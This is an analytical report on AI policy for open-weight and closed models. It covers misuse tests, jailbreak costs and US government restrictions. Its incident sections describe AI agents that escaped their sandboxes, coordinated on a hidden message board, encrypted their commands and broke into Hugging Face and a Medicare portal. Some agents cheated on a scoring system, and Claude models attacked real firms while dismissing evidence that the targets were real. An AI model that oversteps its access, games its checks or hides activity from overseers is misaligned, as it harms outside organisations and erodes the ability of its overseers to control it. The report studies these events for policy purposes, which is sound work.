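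Outsiders could not fully check the first comparison because OpenAI had not published its criteria for "High". METR (2025) reviewed the test's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests fulfilled. The sixth asked for clear criteria, and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and was not asked whether OpenAI should release the weights. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* objects that OpenAI relied on a moving target and its own internal framework, without external oversight. METR's review answers that objection for the test's methods, but not for the decision to release the weights.

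The second comparison is stronger in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same hostile training. Those models' worst case is therefore probably worse than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss adds less to it. But like all marginal reasoning, the comparison accepts whatever DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already released as the baseline, which is a weakness. CFG notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests.

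Neither comparison isolates the effect of openness. The biology tests used o3 without refusals, which represents the case where an attacker has completely defeated OpenAI's safeguards, so *s* equals one. Real customers of o3 faced refusals and could lose their accounts. If those measures stopped most attackers, an open model slightly weaker than o3 could still help more attackers than o3 did.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether filtering the training data had helped. OpenAI had roughly halved several collections of biological text in the data for gpt-oss, but not in the data for its closed o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. The two models did about equally well on biology questions once neither refused to answer. Halving the text therefore made little visible difference, though removing nearly all of it might.

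### Stronger open models and missing tests

The conclusion about gpt-oss probably holds more strongly now, since anyone can download better models. But the same reasoning does not apply to those models. In August 2025, a developer could point out that even o3 scored zero on the simulated networks. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack once. The networks differ, so the two results do not measure progress exactly, but developers can no longer justify publishing a model on the grounds that no model can complete such an attack.

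The biological argument has weakened too. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product it launched in July 2025, as "High" in biology. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If open models are only about four months behind closed ones in biology, as they are in general ability, open models with similar skills should have become available to download during 2026. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued.

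A test of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 suggests that some developers have not built even the fragile safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* relays a TechCrunch report on the test, which the non-profit SaferAI ran. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI ran both models as their developers had released them, so the contrast partly reflects how the two companies trained them. Z.AI could have trained its model to refuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That would not have stopped a skilled attacker, but it would have stopped people who give up when the model declines.

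OpenAI's worst-case test remains unusual. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned filtering training data for safety, but only the documentation for gpt-oss covered tests of a deliberately altered model. None mentioned staged deployment or training to resist alteration. Developers may do such work without reporting it.

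A later and larger review had a similar result. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models in ways that fit their particular risks. They then checked 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026 against these criteria. One family met all four, and most met none. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Casper worked on both.

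Open release makes some tests easier for outsiders. Tse and colleagues note that red teams can attack an open-weight model with the same tools real attackers would use, while they can see only a closed model's answers. But outsiders usually get the weights on the day everyone else does, when the developer can no longer act on what they find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore says that any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include hostile fine-tuning. Nearly all of these model families have no published worst-case test, so people who would exempt open developers because their models are safe enough can't rely on one.

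### How well closed safeguards hold

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published tests of the safeguards on four leading closed models. It attacked each model with 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented techniques and 500 combinations built with expert guidance. The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as a "universal jailbreak" if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one of these fields.

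| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | None | More than $14,200 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None | More than $14,200 |

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the gap between the weakest and strongest models as more than a hundredfold. By these figures, the gap is at least 245-fold for Grok and 51-fold for Gemini. Most of the attacks came from expert guidance, but the random search alone produced 63 on Grok and 18 on Gemini.

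The two good results don't rule out a successful attack. If 1,500 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 500. FAR.AI used only basic, published techniques, so a patient attacker with new ideas might do better. It calls passing its test a minimum rather than proof of security.

For the weaker closed models, *s* may be close to one. Casper and colleagues estimate that undoing an open model's safeguards costs tens of dollars, which is in the same range as the $58 for Grok 4.5. The two costs are not quite comparable, because someone who alters a large open model still needs the hardware to run it, while someone who jailbreaks Grok has an account that xAI can watch and close. Even so, keeping the weights private did little on its own to stop FAR.AI from getting dangerous answers.

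Unlike an open developer, a closed company can repair its model, as The Next Web points out in its account of these findings. This is the main advantage closed models have against misuse, but it depends on the company's willingness to make repairs. Rival companies had already learned to defend against the kinds of weaknesses FAR.AI found in Grok and Gemini, so xAI and Google could have fixed them earlier. A regulator could order such repairs.

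FAR.AI also warns that an attacker refused by one model can try another. Protection therefore depends on the least guarded model that is good enough for the attacker's purpose. A rule that made every closed company match Anthropic's safeguards would close off Grok and Gemini to attackers, but would do little about those for whom GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 is good enough. The rule would help most in the months before an open model matches the closed models' ability.

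### A trial with novices

Tests of safeguards measure *s* and tests of altered models measure the models' ability, but neither directly measures how much more a person can do with the model than without it, *p*₁ − *p*₀. In biology, much of the difficulty lies in handling cells and equipment, and good answers from a model may not help a beginner with that.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial in February 2026 that tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. One group of novices could use mid-2025 AI models and the other had only the internet, with 153 participants in total. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

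Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 or 7 in favour of the AI group. The models could therefore have made success about twice as likely without the researchers detecting it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a doubling, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

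The result still makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned large numbers of beginners into competent laboratory workers, which some people might have expected from the benchmark scores. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result cannot settle the question for 2026. It also does not apply to trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from good advice.

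The trial also varied only whether people had AI, not how they got it. Comparing open with closed access would require a third group using the same model without its provider's safeguards. At about 320 people per group, the trial would need nearly a thousand participants, and a null result would still be hard to interpret. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

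### Harms without an attacker

All of these tests assume a person who wants to do harm, so they are evidence only about misuse. A model can escape its developer's control without such a person. Customer checks and filters on requests would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their test of gpt-oss because the model was far from "High" in that category, and FAR.AI tested only whether models would answer dangerous requests.

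The tests do not measure concentration of power either, and good results could coincide with greater concentration. A company that checks its customers, monitors what they do and can cut any of them off is well protected against misuse, but these same measures give it great control over who benefits from AI.

The tests also didn't measure how much a published paper or a small university model helps an attacker, so the only academic work they cover is the methods that universities helped to invent. On misuse, the tests support minimum safeguards for closed models and stricter requirements before a developer publishes the weights of a very capable model. They don't support restricting closed companies while exempting open developers. Casper and colleagues expect the answer to vary by model, since some might enable serious misuse if published, others might concentrate power if kept closed, and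 others might pose major risks either way.

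## Incidents and misuse on record

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems, which nobody had meant them to attack. Criminals and spies have also deliberately misused AI models. Unlike test scores, these cases show actual harm, but much of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' own logs.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

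An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing and running programs. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release, and it kept their agents in isolated virtual computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents got onto the internet and began communicating through a message board, both without OpenAI's permission. One team noticed some of this in late May, but when the agents' activity knocked out an internal server in early July, the managers who handled the outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its hacking tests.

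One of these tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for answers elsewhere. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data. Copies of one unreleased research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data.

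Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board. The agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.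 OpenAI says that its scoring program never ran the check that worried the agents, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the independent investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their findings are therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI did not act on the warning signs in May.

The Medicare case began in June, when an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. A statistics portal run by Australia's public health insurer blocked access to certain information, and the agent bypassed the restriction. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

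Reports differ on whether this happened in training or testing. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* places it in a training exercise but also cites an OpenAI statement about an evaluation. Either way, the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff read the email the next day. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might not have come to light without that email. By then, OpenAI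 had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

### Anthropic, Google and the outside testers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The security company Irregular had built the tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

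In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

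In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In July it had called the first three cases closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models kept stating that their surroundings were simulated. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence to the contrary and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. To check this, researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after adding signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

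There is less information about Google. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that a Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a hacking test in May, but it gives no source. It also calls the case the first of its kind, which can't be right if Anthropic's case dates from January.

AISI, the British government institute that measured the lag in hacking skills, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During AISI's tests of OpenAI models, monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and OpenAI reports that AISI contained the activity within about an hour. Willison (2026) recounts that an OpenAI model being tested at Irregular exploited a real website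 because its address matched the name of the fictional target. Opus 4.7 had made nearly the same mistake.

### The stage at which the break-ins happened

| Models and targets | When | What was going on | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June | Internal training or testing | OpenAI, in a later review |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | Internal hacking tests | Hugging Face |
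| Anthropic: four cases | From January | Hacking tests by a contractor before release | Anthropic, in later reviews |
| Google: three companies | May | Hacking test | Unclear |
| OpenAI: a real website | Reported in July | Hacking test by a contractor | Irregular |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: AISI's tests | Reported by August | Hacking tests by a government | AISI |

No customer was using the model in any of these cases. A rule that took effect only when a company offered its model to the public would not have applied to them, but requirements for testing and internal use might have applied to some.

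The models faced few barriers because developers at this stage test without the usual safeguards to find out what the model itself can do. OpenAI later found that running its agents with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. It also thinks its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Anthropic reports that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies made these checks afterwards, on their own products and knowing what to look for, so the true protection may be weaker.

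If the checks are roughly right, the public version of a closed model was safer than the version under test. An open-weight model doesn't gain that protection on release, because its users may not add monitoring and filters. This is a reason to worry more about accidents with open models once they are as capable as closed ones, though Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence of such an effect.

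### Closedness, capability or scale

Private weights did not cause any of these break-ins. Even if OpenAI had planned to publish its research model in August, the same agents would have been on the same servers in July. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were also closed during training and testing, and an equally careless test of either could have gone wrong in the same way.

Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to learn of the incidents. A letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office points out that the first of the three incidents went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not start looking until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But an open developer's model is just as hidden before release, and publishing the weights later does not reveal what its agents had already done on the internet.

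Capability explains more. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws, which takes considerable skill. The other break-ins took less skill. Anthropic's models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". In AISI's separate hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models from the time of Opus 4.6, so by the summer of 2026 anyone could probably download a model capable of the simpler attacks.

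However, a capable model does not have to behave like this. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

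Both companies partly blame reinforcement learning. A model trained on scored tasks can learn that cheating raises its score, especially if some tasks are impossible to solve honestly. OpenAI found that its agents increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings during one training run, and that the training had rewarded this. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was more inclined to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems than it had been before this training, or than several of Anthropic's public models were.

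That experiment is some of the best support for step 2 of the shared-methods argument, that the danger lies in the methods. Open developers use reinforcement learning too, and could expect similar behaviour if their tasks were equally flawed. Most developers are also tempted to add tasks faster than anyone can check them. Anthropic admits that by spring 2026 it was producing tasks faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10 per cent of the task sets it was using.

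Scale can explain why the known cases cluster at the largest companies, but shared methods cannot. Such attacks occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that average rate, a university group that made 200 runs would have less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing such an attack. Four of the six runs came from the same test, so a small group that used that test would have had a much higher chance. Still, someone who makes hundreds of thousands of runs will see rare failures that a small laboratory may never encounter.

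Scale also made the failures worse. At OpenAI, agents used the message board to pool computing power that the company had assigned to separate tests, and the agents that reasoned longest did most of the damage. A few of the roughly 1,200 agents refused to take part, but their refusals did not stop the attack. A university group with four GPUs could not have run agents on this scale.

On this evidence, a compute threshold or a rule on testing highly capable agents would fit the 2026 break-ins better than a rule on closed models. Either of these alternatives would currently apply mostly to closed companies anyway. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. It has an interest in presenting its own failure as everybody's problem, but AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months supports its expectation.

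### People who misuse models on purpose

Closed companies sometimes catch their customers misusing a model. Dataconomy (2025) describes several cases from an OpenAI report of October 2025. One was a crime network, apparently based in Cambodia, that tried to use ChatGPT to make its operations more efficient. Another was a Russian influence operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for another company's video generator, so OpenAI could see the prompts but did not control the system that made the videos. OpenAI also stopped accounts associated with the Chinese government.

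The following month, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign linked to China. A wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, describes it as a well-organised group that used the programming tool Claude Code to scout and break into about 30 targets. Anthropic's control over access did not stop the group from getting that far, but it allowed Anthropic to discover the campaign and tell others. The developer of a downloaded model would not have been able to do this.

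The wiki entry is mainly about a different attack, in which one person used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. The security company Gambit Security disclosed it in February 2026, after recovering materials the attacker had used. Investigators can occasionally learn from such materials which AI an attacker used, whether or not a provider was monitoring, but only if the attacker is careless or investigators get hold of the attacker's machines.

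The record of misuse is patchier for open-weight models. It includes the alleged use of Llama by Chinese military researchers and the fake sexual images that Kapoor and colleagues examined. Such images come to light because they circulate and the victims complain. People can seldom tell from a forged email or a working exploit which model wrote it, let alone whether someone had first removed that model's refusals.

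Hugging Face's investigation shows how hard it is to establish what kind of model was used in an attack. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events from the July attack and help from outside specialists, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) could not identify the model behind the agents. It suggested that the model was either a hosted one with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one without restrictions. The main model turned out to be neither, since OpenAI had never released it. If OpenAI had not traced the activity, the worst known incident at a closed company could have been recorded as possible misuse of an open model.

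### Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model

The same attack supplied an argument for open models. To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried using leading commercial models to read the log of their actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that refused were Anthropic's.

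Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, so neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials left the company. The model helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack in hours rather than days. It also deciphered most of the commands that the agents had encrypted, according to a Hugging Face account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

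Hugging Face hosts open models and has an interest in their reputation, but its account is specific and no other evidence contradicts it. The company also says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

The lack of refusals that SaferAI found in GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face, but it would help an intruder just as much. A closed company can offer defenders something similar by relaxing its safeguards for people whose identity it has checked, as Anthropic already does for some partners. If Hugging Face had arranged such access in advance, it would have avoided the refusals. But its data would still have gone to another company, so for the most sensitive work, access to a closed model cannot fully replace a downloadable one.

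This is a good argument against banning capable open models, but a weaker one for exempting their developers from every duty. A requirement to test GLM-5.2 before release would not necessarily have kept it from Hugging Face.

### Why counts of incidents cannot rank open and closed models

Suppose that providers of closed models notice half of all serious misuse and publish a tenth of what they notice, so that 5 per cent of cases become public. Suppose also that only 0.5 per cent of cases involving downloaded open models become public. A record of 20 closed cases and four open ones would then represent 400 real closed cases and 800 real open ones. The record would show five times as many closed cases as open ones, when there were actually half as many. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so the true ratio could be almost anything.

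Incident databases have the same problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, counts break-ins at three organisations as a single event. Anthropic had found and announced the break-ins itself. Counting affected organisations instead would give three, and the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified would then far outnumber everything else in the comparison.

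The companies that search hardest for incidents find the most. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. Information Age reports that OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its own review. A university or a small open developer could not afford a search on that scale, and might not have kept logs to search.

Closed companies do not disclose everything they know, either. In September 2026, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had never made the episode public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had treated such behaviour largely as a research question, to be covered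 in research publications. Fortune (2026) reports that other researchers traced the agents to further sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. They could do this because the agents had written on public pages, and they would have found nothing if the agents had only read files.

The missing cases matter less for questions about how an incident happened. One well-documented break-in is enough to show that a model can harm outsiders before its release. To compare open and closed models, researchers could run Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and closed models of similar ability through simulations like those Anthropic built, giving each model the same tools and instructions. They could start from the Mythos 5 transcript, which Anthropic has published for others to study.

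## Government measures that applied to closed models only

Between January 2025 and August 2026, the United States took four measures that applied only to closed models. Researchers cannot restrict some AI companies and leave others alone to see what happens, so these measures serve as natural experiments. They are rough ones, because officials did not choose the restricted models at random and much else changed in the same months.

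| Measure | What it restricted | What it left free | How long it applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export rule, January 2025 | Sending the weights of very large closed models abroad | Published weights, and use of closed models over the internet | Companies never had to comply |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreigners' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Every other model, open or closed | 18 days, with exceptions after 14 |
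| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Use by anyone outside a small approved group | Every other model, open or closed | 13 days |
| White House review, August 2026 | Release of leading American closed models, if the developer agrees | Open models | No published end |

### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published a rule on exporting advanced chips and AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export control office, would normally have refused a licence for destinations outside a list of 18 partner countries. The rule also covered closed models built elsewhere if their developers had used chips made with American technology. People abroad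 could still use any model through an application or an API.

The bureau observed that the architecture and code of AI models are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. It controlled the weights because the rest is of little use without them, and because training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips running for months. So the bureau accepted something like step 1 of the shared-methods argument but rejected step 2.

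It exempted published weights mainly because open models were weaker. It knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and thought closed companies also had better private algorithms. It concluded that the benefits of free publication outweighed the risks "for now". For example, small research groups could use open models to study AI safety, and small companies had built translation software on them.

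None of this implies that publishing weights makes a model safer. The bureau feared that a terrorist group that stole a model's weights could use all of its capabilities permanently, but the same group could simply download published weights. The exemption also had no upper limit, so a company would have needed a licence to send a very large model to one bank in Brazil but could have published the weights worldwide without one. The bureau promised only to keep monitoring the risks.

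The rule also exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best model with published weights, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. A company could also train published weights further, by up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations and sometimes more, and keep the result private without a licence. Products such as Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Kimi, would have remained exempt.

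The threshold might have missed some of the strongest closed models. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used well over 10²⁶ operations to train Grok-3, but that OpenAI used fewer than 10²⁶ to train each of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have been stifling. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the Commerce Department had only begun the withdrawal and had given no dates for the formal notice and replacement it promised. A year later, Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an article by the law firm Mayer Brown, referred to a policy of not enforcing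 the rule.

No company had to follow the rule, so its effects can't be measured, but its premises can be checked. The best open models have remained weaker than the best closed ones, as the rule assumed, but they trail by only months. DeepSeek published R1, an open model, in the same month that the rule was issued.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 in the second week of June 2026. It is a restricted version of Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected organisations. When a Fable user makes a risky request about hacking or biology, a filter passes it to a weaker model.

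Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the order. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the order was necessary. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

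Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Mondaq, another American company had reportedly warned the officials. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* quotes Anthropic's reply that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

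This is an argument from marginal risk. If Anthropic was right, the order achieved little, because a foreign attacker could have switched to GPT-5.5 the same evening. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong incentive to play the problem down. The government's silence makes its side hard to assess.

The order relied on two legal powers. One, from a 2018 export control law, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers consider the use of both powers novel. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology, or the use of a model over the internet as an export. Three of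 its published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, suggest that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would grant the power to control such use.

Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, also considers the controls unprecedented (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

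On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a group of trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

### Approved customers for GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6. *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers* (Washenko, 2026) reported the restriction on 25 June under the line "So much for voluntary review." OpenAI described it more mildly, saying that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who they were.

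There were about 20 of these partners, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI had said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default".

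OpenAI said it had received a government request, and it cited no order or licence. It may have felt it had little choice, given what had just happened to its main competitor. When legislators are told that a measure is voluntary, they should therefore ask what happens to a company that declines.

### What followed from the June measures

Neither measure was based on whether a model was open or closed. The order named two models from one company, and GPT-5.5, which is also closed, stayed on sale throughout. But the government could not have shut off a downloadable model such as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 by sending a letter.

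The June order shows how much control a closed model gives a government, since one letter ended all use of Fable 5 within hours. People worried about misuse will be reassured that officials can act when they discover a dangerous fault. But customers all over the world lost a tool because of a decision in Washington that nobody explained to them, which will trouble people worried about concentration of power.

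Controlling who could buy GPT-5.6 did not restrict OpenAI's own use of it. The Hugging Face break-in began two days after the public release, and some of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions that officials had just cleared. The officials' tests may have been good at finding out what a customer could do with the model, but they did not cover how safely OpenAI ran its own experiments.

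The measures were also too short to show whether restricting closed companies slows AI development. Neither stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from training new models, and a delay of two or three weeks is small when open models trail closed ones by several months.

### The review settled in August

The June executive order had called for a regular procedure to replace such improvised measures. Officials finished it on 1 August and reviewed it with technology companies three days later. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes a voluntary check for cybersecurity risks in the best models of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Its three unnamed sources said that open models were exempt, as did Axios' sources, though the two reports may have shared some sources.

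Officials have not published their reasons for the exemption. It may have been meant to help the United States compete, which would fit Trump's remark the week before, quoted in The Standard, that he did not want to restrict AI companies so much that "we come in second to China".

Leaving open models out of a voluntary review makes some sense. Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models to Washington, so including open models would mainly have burdened American open developers, who were already behind the Chinese ones. But this is a reason to spare American companies in general, and could equally justify exempting OpenAI. Dahlkamp and colleagues also note that open models were not yet as capable as the best American closed ones. That is a better reason if the concern is danger, but AISI estimates that the gap lasts only four to seven months after a closed model comes out.

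Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, complained that the United States still lacked a predictable process set out in law. He said a voluntary review of closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies.

Smaller and open developers had a different complaint. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had shown the framework to selected large companies and mostly left the others out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy strengthened the biggest companies.

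Even exempt developers had reason to read the rules, because officials were already considering whether to add open models. A developer that does not know the threshold cannot tell whether its next model would cross it. Publishing the framework would resolve much of this complaint and part of Rasser's. The framework was still secret when CBS News checked in September, so outsiders could not tell which models had gone through the review, how long it took or what officials found.

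American policy has since moved away from simply distinguishing open models from closed ones. The White House accord of late September includes Meta and Nvidia. By November, the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI. This requirement would mainly affect users of open models, but it would be based on the models' country of origin rather than their openness.

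### Whether the restrictions drove users to open models

Restricting only closed companies could increase misuse if it sends their customers to downloadable models, which nobody monitors once they are downloaded. Dawn reported that the June measures had increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music start-up, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 had been a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Another founder, Oren Michels, said that companies no longer buy from only one AI developer.

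Dawn's main figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June. Most of that period came before Anthropic received its order on the evening of 12 June.

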